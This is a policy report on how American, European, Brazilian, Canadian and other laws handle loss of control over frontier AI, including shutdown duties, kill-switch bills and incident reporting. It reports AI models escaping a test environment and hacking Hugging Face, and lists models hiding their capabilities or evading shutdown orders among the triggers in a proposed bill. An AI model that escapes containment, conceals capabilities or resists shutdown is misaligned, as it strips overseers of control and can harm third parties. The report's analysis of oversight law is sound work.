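Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted by CSIS), because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of where a system was used, for instance whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum).

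None of these is an objection to an off switch. The first, taken at face value, is an argument for a wider law, since dangerous small models would need to be stoppable too. The second would have the law regulate the use of a model rather than the model itself, which is how most jurisdictions outside the EU already regulate AI. The third fits the explanation from lack of expertise better than the others, because it amounts to saying the state did not yet know enough to set the rules. A California governor has to accept or reject a bill like this one as a whole, so Newsom rejected the shutdown duty along with the rest, whatever he thought of it.

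After vetoing the bill, Governor Newsom commissioned a group of academics to advise on what should replace it. His office released their report on 17 June 2025 (*As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025). According to CSIS, the report treats transparency as the key to progress on frontier safety and proposes evaluations by independent experts and protection for whistleblowers. These measures help outsiders find out that a model is dangerous but do not give anyone the means to stop it.

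### SB 53 drops the duty and names the risk

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which started as a much smaller bill. In July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it, the bill was still titled "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", after a planned public computing cluster called CalCompute. The committee's analysis, *CalCompute* (2025), recorded a Senate vote of 37 to 0. It also said that a frontier model could become autonomous, in the same passage that warned of engineered pandemics. Amendments on 5 September 2025 gave the bill its final name and much of its final content (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*). Newsom signed it later that month.

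The Future of Privacy Forum list what the new law left out of the old bill:

- the full shutdown capability
- all the other duties that would have applied before training started
- annual audits by independent assessors
- the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents
- penalties tied to the cost of the computing power used

SB 53 added a clause on models that evade the control of their developer or user, as one route to catastrophe. According to CSIS, SB 53 was the first state bill to include loss of control among its risks.

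Loss of control was not among the catastrophic risks named in the bill that required an off switch. It was added in the later law, which has no such requirement. The addition weakens the explanation that legislators doubt the risk. If they had thought it fanciful, they could have kept the old list of weapons, crimes and cyberattacks, since nobody was making a longer list a condition of passing the law. However, the addition demanded little of developers, who each write their own framework and set their own thresholds, so a half-convinced legislator could have voted for it without much thought. The clause shows that California took the risk seriously enough to mention, but not that it was ready to impose a burdensome duty.

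SB 53 did not at first require developers to hire an outside evaluator. Legislators added that requirement in July 2025 but removed it before the bill reached the governor. Developers must instead disclose whether they used one. An earlier draft would also have let the attorney general write rules on which models and developers the law covered. The final version leaves this to the legislature, with recommendations from the Department of Technology.

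But legislators also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Since they made this definition stricter while cutting back the bill overall, removing the outside evaluator was a choice about that provision and not just part of a general trimming.

### The clause reaches New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature approved in June 2025, shows the same trade within a single bill. Like California's SB 53, it had no shutdown duty, but it forbade developers to deploy a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum found no such standard in SB 53. Harm counted only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in it, and nobody could reasonably have prevented it.

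When signing a bill, a New York governor can negotiate changes to it with the legislature, known as chapter amendments. The amendments to RAISE brought it close to SB 53. According to CSIS, the final amendment added loss of control. The amendments also removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The first version had required outside evaluations of models, which met fierce opposition, and had included whistleblower protections. The signed text contains neither provision.

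The final act mentions loss of control more often than the earlier version, but probably protects against it less. A developer that expected its model to slip out of control and cause mass casualties would have broken the earlier version by deploying it, whereas the final act requires the developer to describe how it handles that risk. The two versions might have differed less in practice, because the earlier ban depended on the vague word "unreasonable" and a violation would have been difficult to prove before any harm occurred.

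Illinois took the clause over too, but kept a provision that the other two states had dropped. The table compares the versions.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE before its final form | RAISE, final | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Loss of control among catastrophic risks | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory outside evaluation or audit | Yes, yearly | No; in the July 2025 draft | In the first version | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |
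| Highest penalties | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Requirements for outside checks failed in California and New York but passed in Illinois a year later, so opposition from companies had not made them impossible to enact. The sponsors of the newer state bills did not, however, propose the shutdown duty. A CSIS comparison that ends in June 2026 found it in none of the bills that followed SB 1047 in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. CSIS concluded that the idea had lost support, partly because of feedback from AI companies.

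Two bills that have not passed differ on whether to list loss of control as a risk. Massachusetts's S. 2630 includes it and leaves outside evaluation optional, as California does. Michigan's H.B. 4668 leaves it out but makes outside evaluation compulsory. Both bills cover the three risks that CSIS found in every state bill it examined: weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and cyberattacks.

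The three enacted laws mention loss of control in nearly identical wording, and when RAISE was on the governor's desk, the main question for observers was how closely New York would align with California. It is more accurate to say that California decided to include loss of control in 2025 and two other legislatures later used the same text than that three legislatures each decided separately. The laws are therefore weak evidence of what American legislators in general believe.

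### What this does to the contrast with Europe

The EU's AI Act has no shutdown duty for frontier models. CSIS reports that the legislators who negotiated it, even those in the European Parliament who wanted the strictest rules, never considered one. Nor did they consider extending obligations to the companies that supply computing power, as SB 1047 would have done. Experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. Member states' governments were reluctant to put any obligations on frontier developers.

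CSIS says nobody entertained "mandatory shutdown authority". The phrase cannot cover every power to stop an AI system, because the EU AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems and lets the Commission have a model withdrawn from the market. The claim makes sense if it concerns the kind of duty in SB 1047, which would have applied to frontier model developers from before training began.

On that reading, California and the EU lack the same provision for different reasons. California's legislature passed a shutdown duty that the governor vetoed, while EU legislators seem never to have considered one. The EU's silence on this provision therefore needs explaining, as other countries' silence does. Loss of control was not named in the European regime until experts and companies argued over the Code of Practice, so it is also hard to argue that European legislators were simply bolder about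 it than American ones.

Some of the people who worked on the EU's Code were also involved in California's debate. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, publicly supported SB 1047 and began chairing one of the Code's working groups shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another group and co-authored Newsom's expert report. CSIS conclude that the American and European rules developed together, with many of the same academics, companies and campaigners involved, and that Europe did not simply export its model. If so, whether a country's rules include a loss-of-control provision may depend partly on whether these people helped draft them. CSIS note that people from the Global South were conspicuously absent.

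### Bills in Congress

No federal law mentions loss of control as a risk that frontier developers must manage, but several proposals do. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for advanced AI systems. The bill names loss of control and uses the very broad definition that Stix and colleagues quote.

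The most complete proposal was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the announcement from Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a covered system. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order them to use it. The response would be graduated, from slowing a system down to stopping it. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence.

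Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) lists loss of control among the events that could trigger an order, along with a model's attempts to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Some of these could happen before anyone is hurt, whereas the state laws require companies to report loss of control only if it causes injury. The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

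Two days before the bill appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu cited the incident as a reason for the bill. He also cited the government's use of an export law against two Anthropic models that June, which his office called an awkward way to shut them down. CSIS describes that order more narrowly, as blocking access for non-US citizens. Under either account, the episode suggests that the federal government can restrict a model quickly without a loss-of-control law, though only by using a statute meant for something else. An export rule would do little against a model misbehaving inside its developer's own data centre.

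Other members of Congress have proposed bills that go further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes the sponsors' aim of stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Representative Brad Sherman's bill addresses the danger of AI that becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, and leaves aside AI as a tool in human hands, according to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. Neither bill has become law.

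The proposal with the most powerful backers is narrower. In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (the senior Democrat in the talks) were negotiating a bill on frontier models. They had published no text, so the details here come from what aides and others close to the negotiations told Reuters, as relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how strong this power should be, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

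Cruz said the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, and he did not mention loss of control. His description may be incomplete, and a duty to prevent "catastrophic risks" could cover a model that evades its developer, as the EU's general duty does. However, a bill that defined the term by weapons would cover a model that helps a terrorist but not one that acts on its own.

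The definition matters especially because the draft would also override (preempt) state AI laws, which are the only enacted American texts that name loss of control for frontier developers. If Congress passed a bill of this kind with a list limited to biological and nuclear threats, the United States could gain a halting power but lose the state provisions that name loss of control. Congress had not passed such a bill by early December. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise.

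### The shutdown idea returns to California

CSIS's judgement that the kill switch had lost traction was reasonable in June 2026 but out of date by the end of the year. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations that included emergency authority for the state to shut down dangerous models. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations also included independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The EU's Code lists something very similar among the sources of loss of control.

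Newsom now favoured a measure that was in one respect stronger than the bill he had vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep an off switch, and the new plan would also let officials order its use. He said the federal government had failed to act, and the announcement cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments. His support for the plan can be read as consistent with the veto, since he had asked for empirical evidence in 2024 and there was a good deal of it by late 2026. He was also about to leave office, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, would sign or veto any resulting law.

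The bills followed on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that analysed both of Wiener's bills, would rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section reading by a blogger who supports the bill, summarises it as SB 53 with real enforcement. The bill would add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks and lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, matching the EU's. It would also bring back outside evaluation in a much stronger form, with independent auditors stationed inside the companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026).

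AB 1 also has a section on emergency shutdown. Mowshowitz thinks the bill carries out the recommendations in Newsom's plan, so the section presumably lets the state order a shutdown. As the bill moves through the legislature, the main question is whether developers would have to prove in advance that they could obey such an order.

The second major bill, SB 27, is the only one of these proposals whose title mentions control of AI. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require large frontier developers to publish monthly, independently verifiable reports on how they divide their computing power between safety work and building more capable systems. It would also limit the share they can use for self-improvement. His office presents the bill as a safeguard against "rapidly escalating AI capabilities" in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation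 to protect consumers*.

SB 27 would give its powers to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary of Becker's press release, the office could set limits on computing power, require that a minimum share of it go to reducing risk, and delay or restrict a company's internal use of models that automate AI research. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The power over internal use would go beyond the Commission's halting power in the EU. It could also be used earlier than an off switch, to slow work that might produce a model nobody can control.

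Becker gave loss of control as his reason, saying that self-improvement could produce growth in capabilities "that would blow through our ability to control it", according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). The article also mentions a proposal for criminal liability when a developer's model escapes human control. Attorney General Rob Bonta, a sponsor of both AB 1 and SB 27, had recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

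Other senators introduced a package that, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), combines a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI with safety standards, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. The package probably corresponds to SB 11, which would impose a moratorium, and SB 13, which Mowshowitz believes would build on AB 1. He mentions both bills without analysing them. A shutdown plan is closer to SB 1047's duty than to Newsom's emergency power, because the developer must plan in advance how to stop the model.

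All of these are proposals, and the session does not start in earnest until 4 January 2027. SB 1047 also had strong support in the legislature and never became law. Still, the return of shutdown provisions suggests that American legislators had not settled the question against them. Mowshowitz wrote that SB 27 would have been well outside the range of acceptable opinion a year earlier. The arguments about off switches were much the same in 2024, so the shift came mainly from the run of incidents and the speed of AI research.

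### What drafts cannot show

SB 1047 contained a shutdown duty, but apparently no version of SB 53 did, so no amendment removed it and no committee had to give a reason. SB 53's author had just seen SB 1047 fail, and he had an expert report that pointed towards transparency. He may have thought a shutdown duty was unworkable, or only that it couldn't pass. If SB 1047 had never existed, the duty's absence from SB 53 would look like an oversight. Michigan's bill leaves loss of control off its list of risks, and its text gives no reason.

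Even when drafts show a deletion, they are poor evidence of the motive. New York's governor and legislature negotiated the last changes to RAISE, and the text does not record who asked for what. Legislators may have dropped outside evaluators from SB 53 because companies objected to the cost, because too few qualified evaluators existed, or because someone traded them for votes. The first reason would support the explanation based on competition for investment, and the second would support the one based on lack of expertise. Telling these reasons apart requires lobbying records and dates.

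Even that evidence is unavailable for most of the countries with no loss-of-control provision, because they have no equivalent of SB 1047 to compare with the final law. For those countries, one can still compare the new law with the older laws that its drafters already had available.

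## Did data protection law set the pattern?

Brazil's AI bill borrows openly from an older privacy statute, and Canada introduced its AI bill and a privacy reform as a single package. Neither AI bill has become law, but their texts are a good test of whether AI laws omit loss of control because they inherited their approach from data protection law.

The inheritance would work in four steps:

1. A privacy statute gives people rights against decisions that machines make about them.
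2. A regulator and a body of specialist lawyers grow up around those rights.
3. When the legislature wants an AI bill, these specialists draft it or advise on it, because few other people in the country have worked on the subject.
4. They build the bill around familiar questions, such as who is affected, what the system decided about them and how they can challenge it.

A model that has escaped its developer's control doesn't fit those questions. It may not have made a decision about anyone in particular.

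The fourth step is customary but not logically necessary. Data protection authorities can also order organisations, including AI developers, to stop an activity. In July 2024, Brazil's National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) ordered Meta to stop training AI models on Brazilian users' posts. But the ANPD could act only because Meta was using personal data. That power might not have applied if a developer had trained a model on unobjectionable data and then lost control of the model.

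### Brazil's two Article 20s

Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law, passed in 2018, lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and rest solely on automated processing of their personal data. These include decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. The organisation must explain its criteria and procedures on request, unless they are trade secrets. The law originally required a human to carry out the review, but a 2019 amendment removed that requirement.

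The AI bill, PL 2338/2023, builds on this. AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) contains an English text of the version that Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in May 2023. Its chapter on the rights of affected people comes before its provisions on categories of risk. Affected people could ask for the criteria and procedures behind a decision, contest it and request human intervention. The right to human intervention would restore what the 2019 amendment removed. These rights would also cover recommendations and predictions. The bill refers to the data protection law for the deletion of improperly used data. It also sets the same maximum fine as that law, 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million per infraction.

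People who work on data protection also helped draft the AI bill. According to The Brazilian Report, the Senate was worried that an earlier bill was too weak, so it formed a committee of legal experts under Judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, which worked throughout 2022. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, write that their own organisation, the research group Data Privacy Brasil, took part in the drafting through its co-director Bruno Bioni. They have an interest in claiming influence, but FIEMG (2025), an industry federation with no such interest, also describes the data protection law as a key instrument in the bill's structure. The evidence from Brazil therefore supports the first three steps of the mechanism well.

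Data protection law was not the only source. Privacy Security Academy's *The Brazilian Bill of Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls the bill "largely inspired by European legislation", and Article 20 of the bill supports this. It lists the same five requirements, in the same order, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its results, override them, and interrupt its operation. The Brazilian list leaves out the words "stop button" but keeps the power to interrupt, so the bill would create a shutdown duty that has the same limits as Europe's and resembles nothing in Brazil's data protection law.

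The committee finished in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Its bill had little on general-purpose systems beyond requiring their providers to include the intended purposes in a preliminary risk assessment. The timing could explain this gap without any influence from data protection law.

The Senate's later version is a better test because it came after the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "issues of control". Brazil had signed the declaration more than a year before senators approved the text on 10 December 2024, as the Senado Federal records. The new text defined general-purpose AI and, DataGuidance reports, added obligations based on "systemic risk". That term comes from the EU's AI Act, which defines it by effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Brazil's definition mentions only "individual and social fundamental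 rights". The drafters thus had a European definition that covered public safety, and they narrowed it to rights. This is the strongest textual evidence in either country for inheritance from data protection law.

Even this evidence is ambiguous, because the wording of Brazil's definition of systemic risk is narrower than the EU's, but the difference may be small in practice. Brazil's constitution lists health and security among its social rights, so a court might well accept that a model posed a systemic risk if it escaped control and disabled hospitals.

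Shortly before the vote, a Senate committee also deleted a requirement that developers of generative AI identify and reduce foreseeable risks before commercial release. The deleted text, which Zanatta and Rielli reproduce, covered risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. It did not mention loss of control, so the deletion cannot explain why the bill omits the subject.

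| | Data protection law | AI bill as introduced, 2023 | Senate version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to a review | Decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data | Decisions, recommendations and predictions with legal or significant effects | Same kinds of output, but only from high-risk systems |
| Review by a person | Removed in 2019 | Yes, unless proven impossible | Yes, within the state of the art |
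| General-purpose AI | Not covered as such | Provider assesses intended purposes | Defined, with duties based on systemic risk |
| Regulator | ANPD | An authority that the government would choose | ANPD, coordinating sector regulators |

Senators gave the ANPD its coordinating role after dropping the idea of a single central enforcer. The bill would require developers and users of high-risk systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights, which they could do alongside the impact reports that data protection law already requires. It went to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 and was still in committee at the end of July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues.

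### Canada's AI bill and its privacy twin

Canada's AI bill looks like an even clearer case of inheritance, because it was part of a privacy bill. According to Mondaq's *Amendments Submitted Regarding Canada's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Bill C-27 of 2022 would have enacted three statutes: a new consumer privacy act, an act setting up a data protection tribunal, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

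AIDA required companies to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output from "high-impact" systems, and left most of the detail to later regulations. It defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. This fits the explanation that AI laws inherited their approach from data protection law, although much of the law on accidents and consumer goods defines harm in the same way. The right to an explanation of an automated decision was in the privacy act, which was part of the same bill, rather than in AIDA.

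In November 2023, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee amendments to AIDA, with reasons for each. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) identifies several models for AIDA there, and privacy law is not prominent among them. It calls the right to equality and freedom from discrimination AIDA's "cornerstone" and links this to the Canadian Human Rights Act. Listing high-impact uses in a schedule follows the approach of laws on dangerous goods and hazardous products. Several other changes bring AIDA closer to the EU's AI Act.

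The uses listed in Canada were hiring, access to services, biometrics, online content, health care, courts and policing. Most of these involve decisions about a person. But a new AI and Data Commissioner inside the industry department, rather than the existing Privacy Commissioner, would have enforced the law. The second and third steps of the mechanism therefore have much weaker support in Canada than in Brazil.

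The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems. Before release, a developer would have had to:

- assess the adverse effects of any reasonably foreseeable use
- reduce the risks and test whether its measures worked
- build in whatever features for human oversight the regulations prescribed
- have a qualified third party assess its compliance.

Whoever ran the system would have had to shut it down after finding that it had caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against such harm were not working, and keep it off until better safeguards were in place. This duty would also have covered near misses. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop operating a general-purpose system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm.

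The amended AIDA would therefore have included a power to halt AI systems and a reporting duty that covered near misses. This suggests that a bill with roots in privacy law can include such provisions. A minister could have used the power against a model that was escaping control, but only if the model was already on the market, because AIDA did not apply to research and development. The department adopted that limit partly to match the EU.

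The department justified the duties on general-purpose systems by the scale at which these systems operate, and its main example was undetectable synthetic content that spreads disinformation. It did not mention loss of control among its reasons. Its officials almost certainly knew about that risk, since the same document cites Canada's part in the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley four weeks earlier.

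The bill was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, at Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's request, and it died along with every other unfinished government bill. Its failure is therefore not evidence of Canada's views on loss of control, but it meant that nobody wrote the regulations that might have covered the risk. Canada has since preferred a national strategy to a new AI act.

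### What shared wording can prove

A matching fine and a direct cross-reference are good evidence that Brazil's drafters drew on the data protection law. That borrowing explains why certain clauses are in the bill, but not why others are missing, because drafters who copy clauses can also write their own.

Brazil's senators added some provisions that could not have come from data protection law. Their text bans autonomous weapons and makes AI developers pay for copyrighted works. Musicians, actors and film-makers had campaigned for the copyright rules. Zanatta and Rielli, who describe the year's lobbying in detail, mention no comparable campaign about loss of control. The bill may have inherited its default contents from data protection law, while additions needed somebody to ask for them. If so, the lack of an advocate for rules on loss of control matters as much as the data protection template.

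It is also unclear which came first, the lawyers' influence or the Senate's priorities. The Senate may have consulted privacy lawyers because senators already cared most about discrimination and surveillance, in which case the bill would have had much the same priorities whoever wrote it. Brazil's data protection law also follows the EU's in many respects, so some of the resemblance between the two Brazilian texts may come from both following EU law.

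### Inherited institutions

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that this kind of reuse is common. Of the 144 bodies they counted with a role in governing general-purpose AI, governments created only 31 for AI. Another 84 are older bodies that have since gained a formal AI mandate, and 29 are older bodies that have no such mandate but whose work affects AI.

These figures support path dependence in general, but they suggest that data protection played only a modest part in it. Only 15 of the 144 bodies are data protection authorities, compared with 53 ministries and 33 sectoral regulators. If AI laws reflect the habits of the bodies that administer them, they should reflect those of ministries and of bank or telecoms supervisors at least as much as those of privacy regulators.

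Schwab and colleagues write that risk-assessment duties outside the EU mostly concern fundamental rights and general societal harm, "language inherited from data protection". They say this in passing and don't trace particular clauses to particular statutes. Rights language can also come from a constitution or from human rights law, as Canada's did. Schwab and colleagues present the broader link between borrowed institutions and the pattern of duties as a hypothesis for others to test.

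Incident reporting shows more concretely how an inherited rule can miss a new risk. Eight of the reporting provisions in the study use channels that governments built for other problems, such as financial crime, cyberattacks and data breaches. These channels tend to keep their old triggers, so there may be no duty to report an AI failure that doesn't involve a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction.

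However, officials can change a trigger when they want to. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told firms to report suspicions arising from generative AI or deepfakes, and India added AI-assisted hacking to the events that firms must report within six hours. The data protection commissioner in Dubai's financial free zone went further, using existing powers over certification bodies to set up a scheme for checking compliance with the zone's rule on retaining control of autonomous systems.

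Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, suggests a different origin for AI laws. *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski's 2023 article, describes risk regulation as a "legal transplant", a set of rules that lawmakers bring in from elsewhere. Its possible sources include American environmental law and corporate risk management. In Kaminski's account, data protection law is itself a mixture, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines individual rights with risk regulation.

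According to Kaminski, borrowing risk regulation brings "policy baggage". Regulators who take this approach usually try to make a technology fit for use, and seldom consider whether people should use it at all. The approach also handles unquantifiable harms badly, and loss of control is very difficult to quantify. This could help explain why laws that address the risk mostly require assessments and safety frameworks rather than a means of stopping the model. It cannot explain why other laws omit the risk altogether, since the EU and California also rely on risk regulation and their laws address loss of control.

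### Why Europe is a problem for the explanation

The EU has the most developed data protection law. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and many countries have copied its approach. The EU also has the fullest set of loss-of-control provisions anywhere, which suggests that a strong data protection tradition is not enough to keep loss of control out of AI rules.

One reply is that the EU had a second tradition to draw on. As Kaminski notes, the European Commission built its 2021 draft of the AI Act on product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and machines. Product safety law requires checks on a product before anyone sells it, whereas a right of review helps a person after a decision about them. European rules had long required emergency stops on most machinery, and the AI Act's stop button was already in the 2021 draft. This part of the reply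 is convincing, because a shutdown duty follows naturally from product safety law but not from data protection law.

The reply is weaker for frontier models. The 2021 draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models. National governments proposed some rules for general-purpose systems in December 2022, the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on the present rules in December 2023. Product safety law normally judges a product by its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The new rules therefore departed from both product safety law and data protection law. ChatGPT, which appeared while the bill was still open to amendment, influenced them more.

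Timing cannot be the whole answer either, because Canada amended its bill in the same months, with the same models in the news, and Brazil did so a year later. All three added duties for general-purpose AI, but they differed partly in what happened next. The EU passed its Act, with a non-binding recital that mentions unintended "issues of control" and models that copy themselves. The experts who wrote the Code of Practice then added loss of control by name. Canada left the equivalent details to regulations, but its bill died before they were made. The gap in Canada's bill may therefore owe more to the bill's failure to pass than to its origins in a privacy package. The gap in Brazil's bill is harder to explain this way, because its senators wrote a definition of systemic risk into the bill itself.

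A narrower version of the explanation fits the European case. How much a country's main AI law says about loss of control may depend on whether legislators used data protection as their starting point, rather than on how strong their data protection law is. California has one of the strictest privacy laws in the United States, and its privacy agency writes rules on automated decisions, but the legislature kept that work separate from SB 53, its law on frontier models. The EU likewise gave general-purpose models a separate chapter. Brazil, by contrast, covered people's rights and general-purpose AI in one bill and defined the dangers in terms of rights.

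South Korea is the main difficulty for the explanation that data protection law set the pattern. It wrote a separate AI law instead of extending its privacy statute, and still left out loss of control.

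## Competition for AI investment: timing and lobbying

South Korea's AI act already had little on loss of control when the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, a few weeks before Donald Trump returned to the White House and US policy swung towards deregulation. If governments leave loss of control out of their laws because they fear losing AI investment, the gaps should have appeared or widened after that swing.

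"Competition for investment" can refer to two causes. Ministers may hold back a rule because they expect companies to put laboratories, data centres or new products elsewhere, even if no company has threatened to. Companies may also write letters, meet officials and fund election campaigns until legislators drop the rule. The first cause should show up in what officials say about investment, and the second in amendments that follow a company's objection. The two often occur together, since a threat to leave is a common form of pressure. A law on models sold in a territory still applies to a company that moves its headquarters away, so fear of losing investment makes most sense for data centres, research jobs and early access to new products.

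### Six governments before and after January 2025

| | Planned or in force before | Dropped or passed after | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Executive order requiring developers to report safety tests | Order revoked, January 2025; order against state AI laws, December 2025 | American dominance in AI |
| Canada | AI bill with duties on general-purpose systems, which died on 6 January 2025 | No new AI bill of that kind | Economic benefit, with less stress on warnings and regulation |
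| Australia | Ten mandatory guardrails, proposed in September 2024 | Guardrails shelved, December 2025; duties on frontier developers announced, November 2026 | At first, that existing laws were enough; later, safety and public trust |
| Japan | Ruling-party proposal for duties on large-model developers, February 2024 | AI Promotion Act, May 2025, without penalties | Japan lagged in AI, and the public was uneasy about it |
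| India | No general AI law planned | Voluntary guidelines, November 2025 | Existing laws covered most of the risks |
| Chile | Bill based on categories of risk, introduced in May 2024 | Still a bill at the end of July 2026 | The bill's own aims were innovation and respect for rights |

Canada's AI bill died when Parliament was prorogued for domestic political reasons, two weeks before Trump took office. The policy turn that followed could explain only why nobody revived it. Evan Solomon, whom Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, expressed the investment motive fairly directly the following month, when he said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy could benefit.

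Japan moved away from binding duties on AI developers before Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February 2024 a team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law that would require developers of designated large models to test them for safety and report to the government. By December 2024 a government study group had drafted a report in favour of a much lighter law. The act that followed asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but sets no fines. Ministers wanted Japan to become the world's most AI-friendly country and presented the act as a remedy for slow AI adoption. Competition therefore clearly influenced the act, but Trump had little to do with the decision to avoid strict rules.

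India had a similar episode earlier, in March 2024, when the IT ministry told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested AI models. Founders of AI start-ups protested, and the ministry withdrew the requirement two weeks later. India's guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among their principles, an approach the country was already taking.

The evidence is thinnest for Chile. President Gabriel Boric's government introduced the bill and modelled it partly on the EU's AI Act. José Antonio Kast, who had campaigned on cutting taxes and permits to attract investment, succeeded Boric in March 2026. Schwab and colleagues still listed the bill as pending that July. By then it had been in Congress for more than two years, and Boric had been president for nearly all of that time, so the change of government explains little of the delay.

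### Washington changes course

The US federal government is the only one of the six that clearly withdrew a provision on loss of control. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It defined these models partly by dangerous abilities, including evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (thesynthesisai, *The Vetting*, 2026). Three days later he signed an order making it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI.

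This is good evidence for the investment explanation, though the loss was smaller than the text suggests. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but never finished it. Biden's order also didn't require anyone to reduce the risk.

The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to CSIS, it called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and it recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. The plan also recommended investing in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs". The administration would have had little reason to recommend research on control if it thought loss of control was fanciful, so the plan is consistent with accepting that there is a technical problem but objecting to regulating it.

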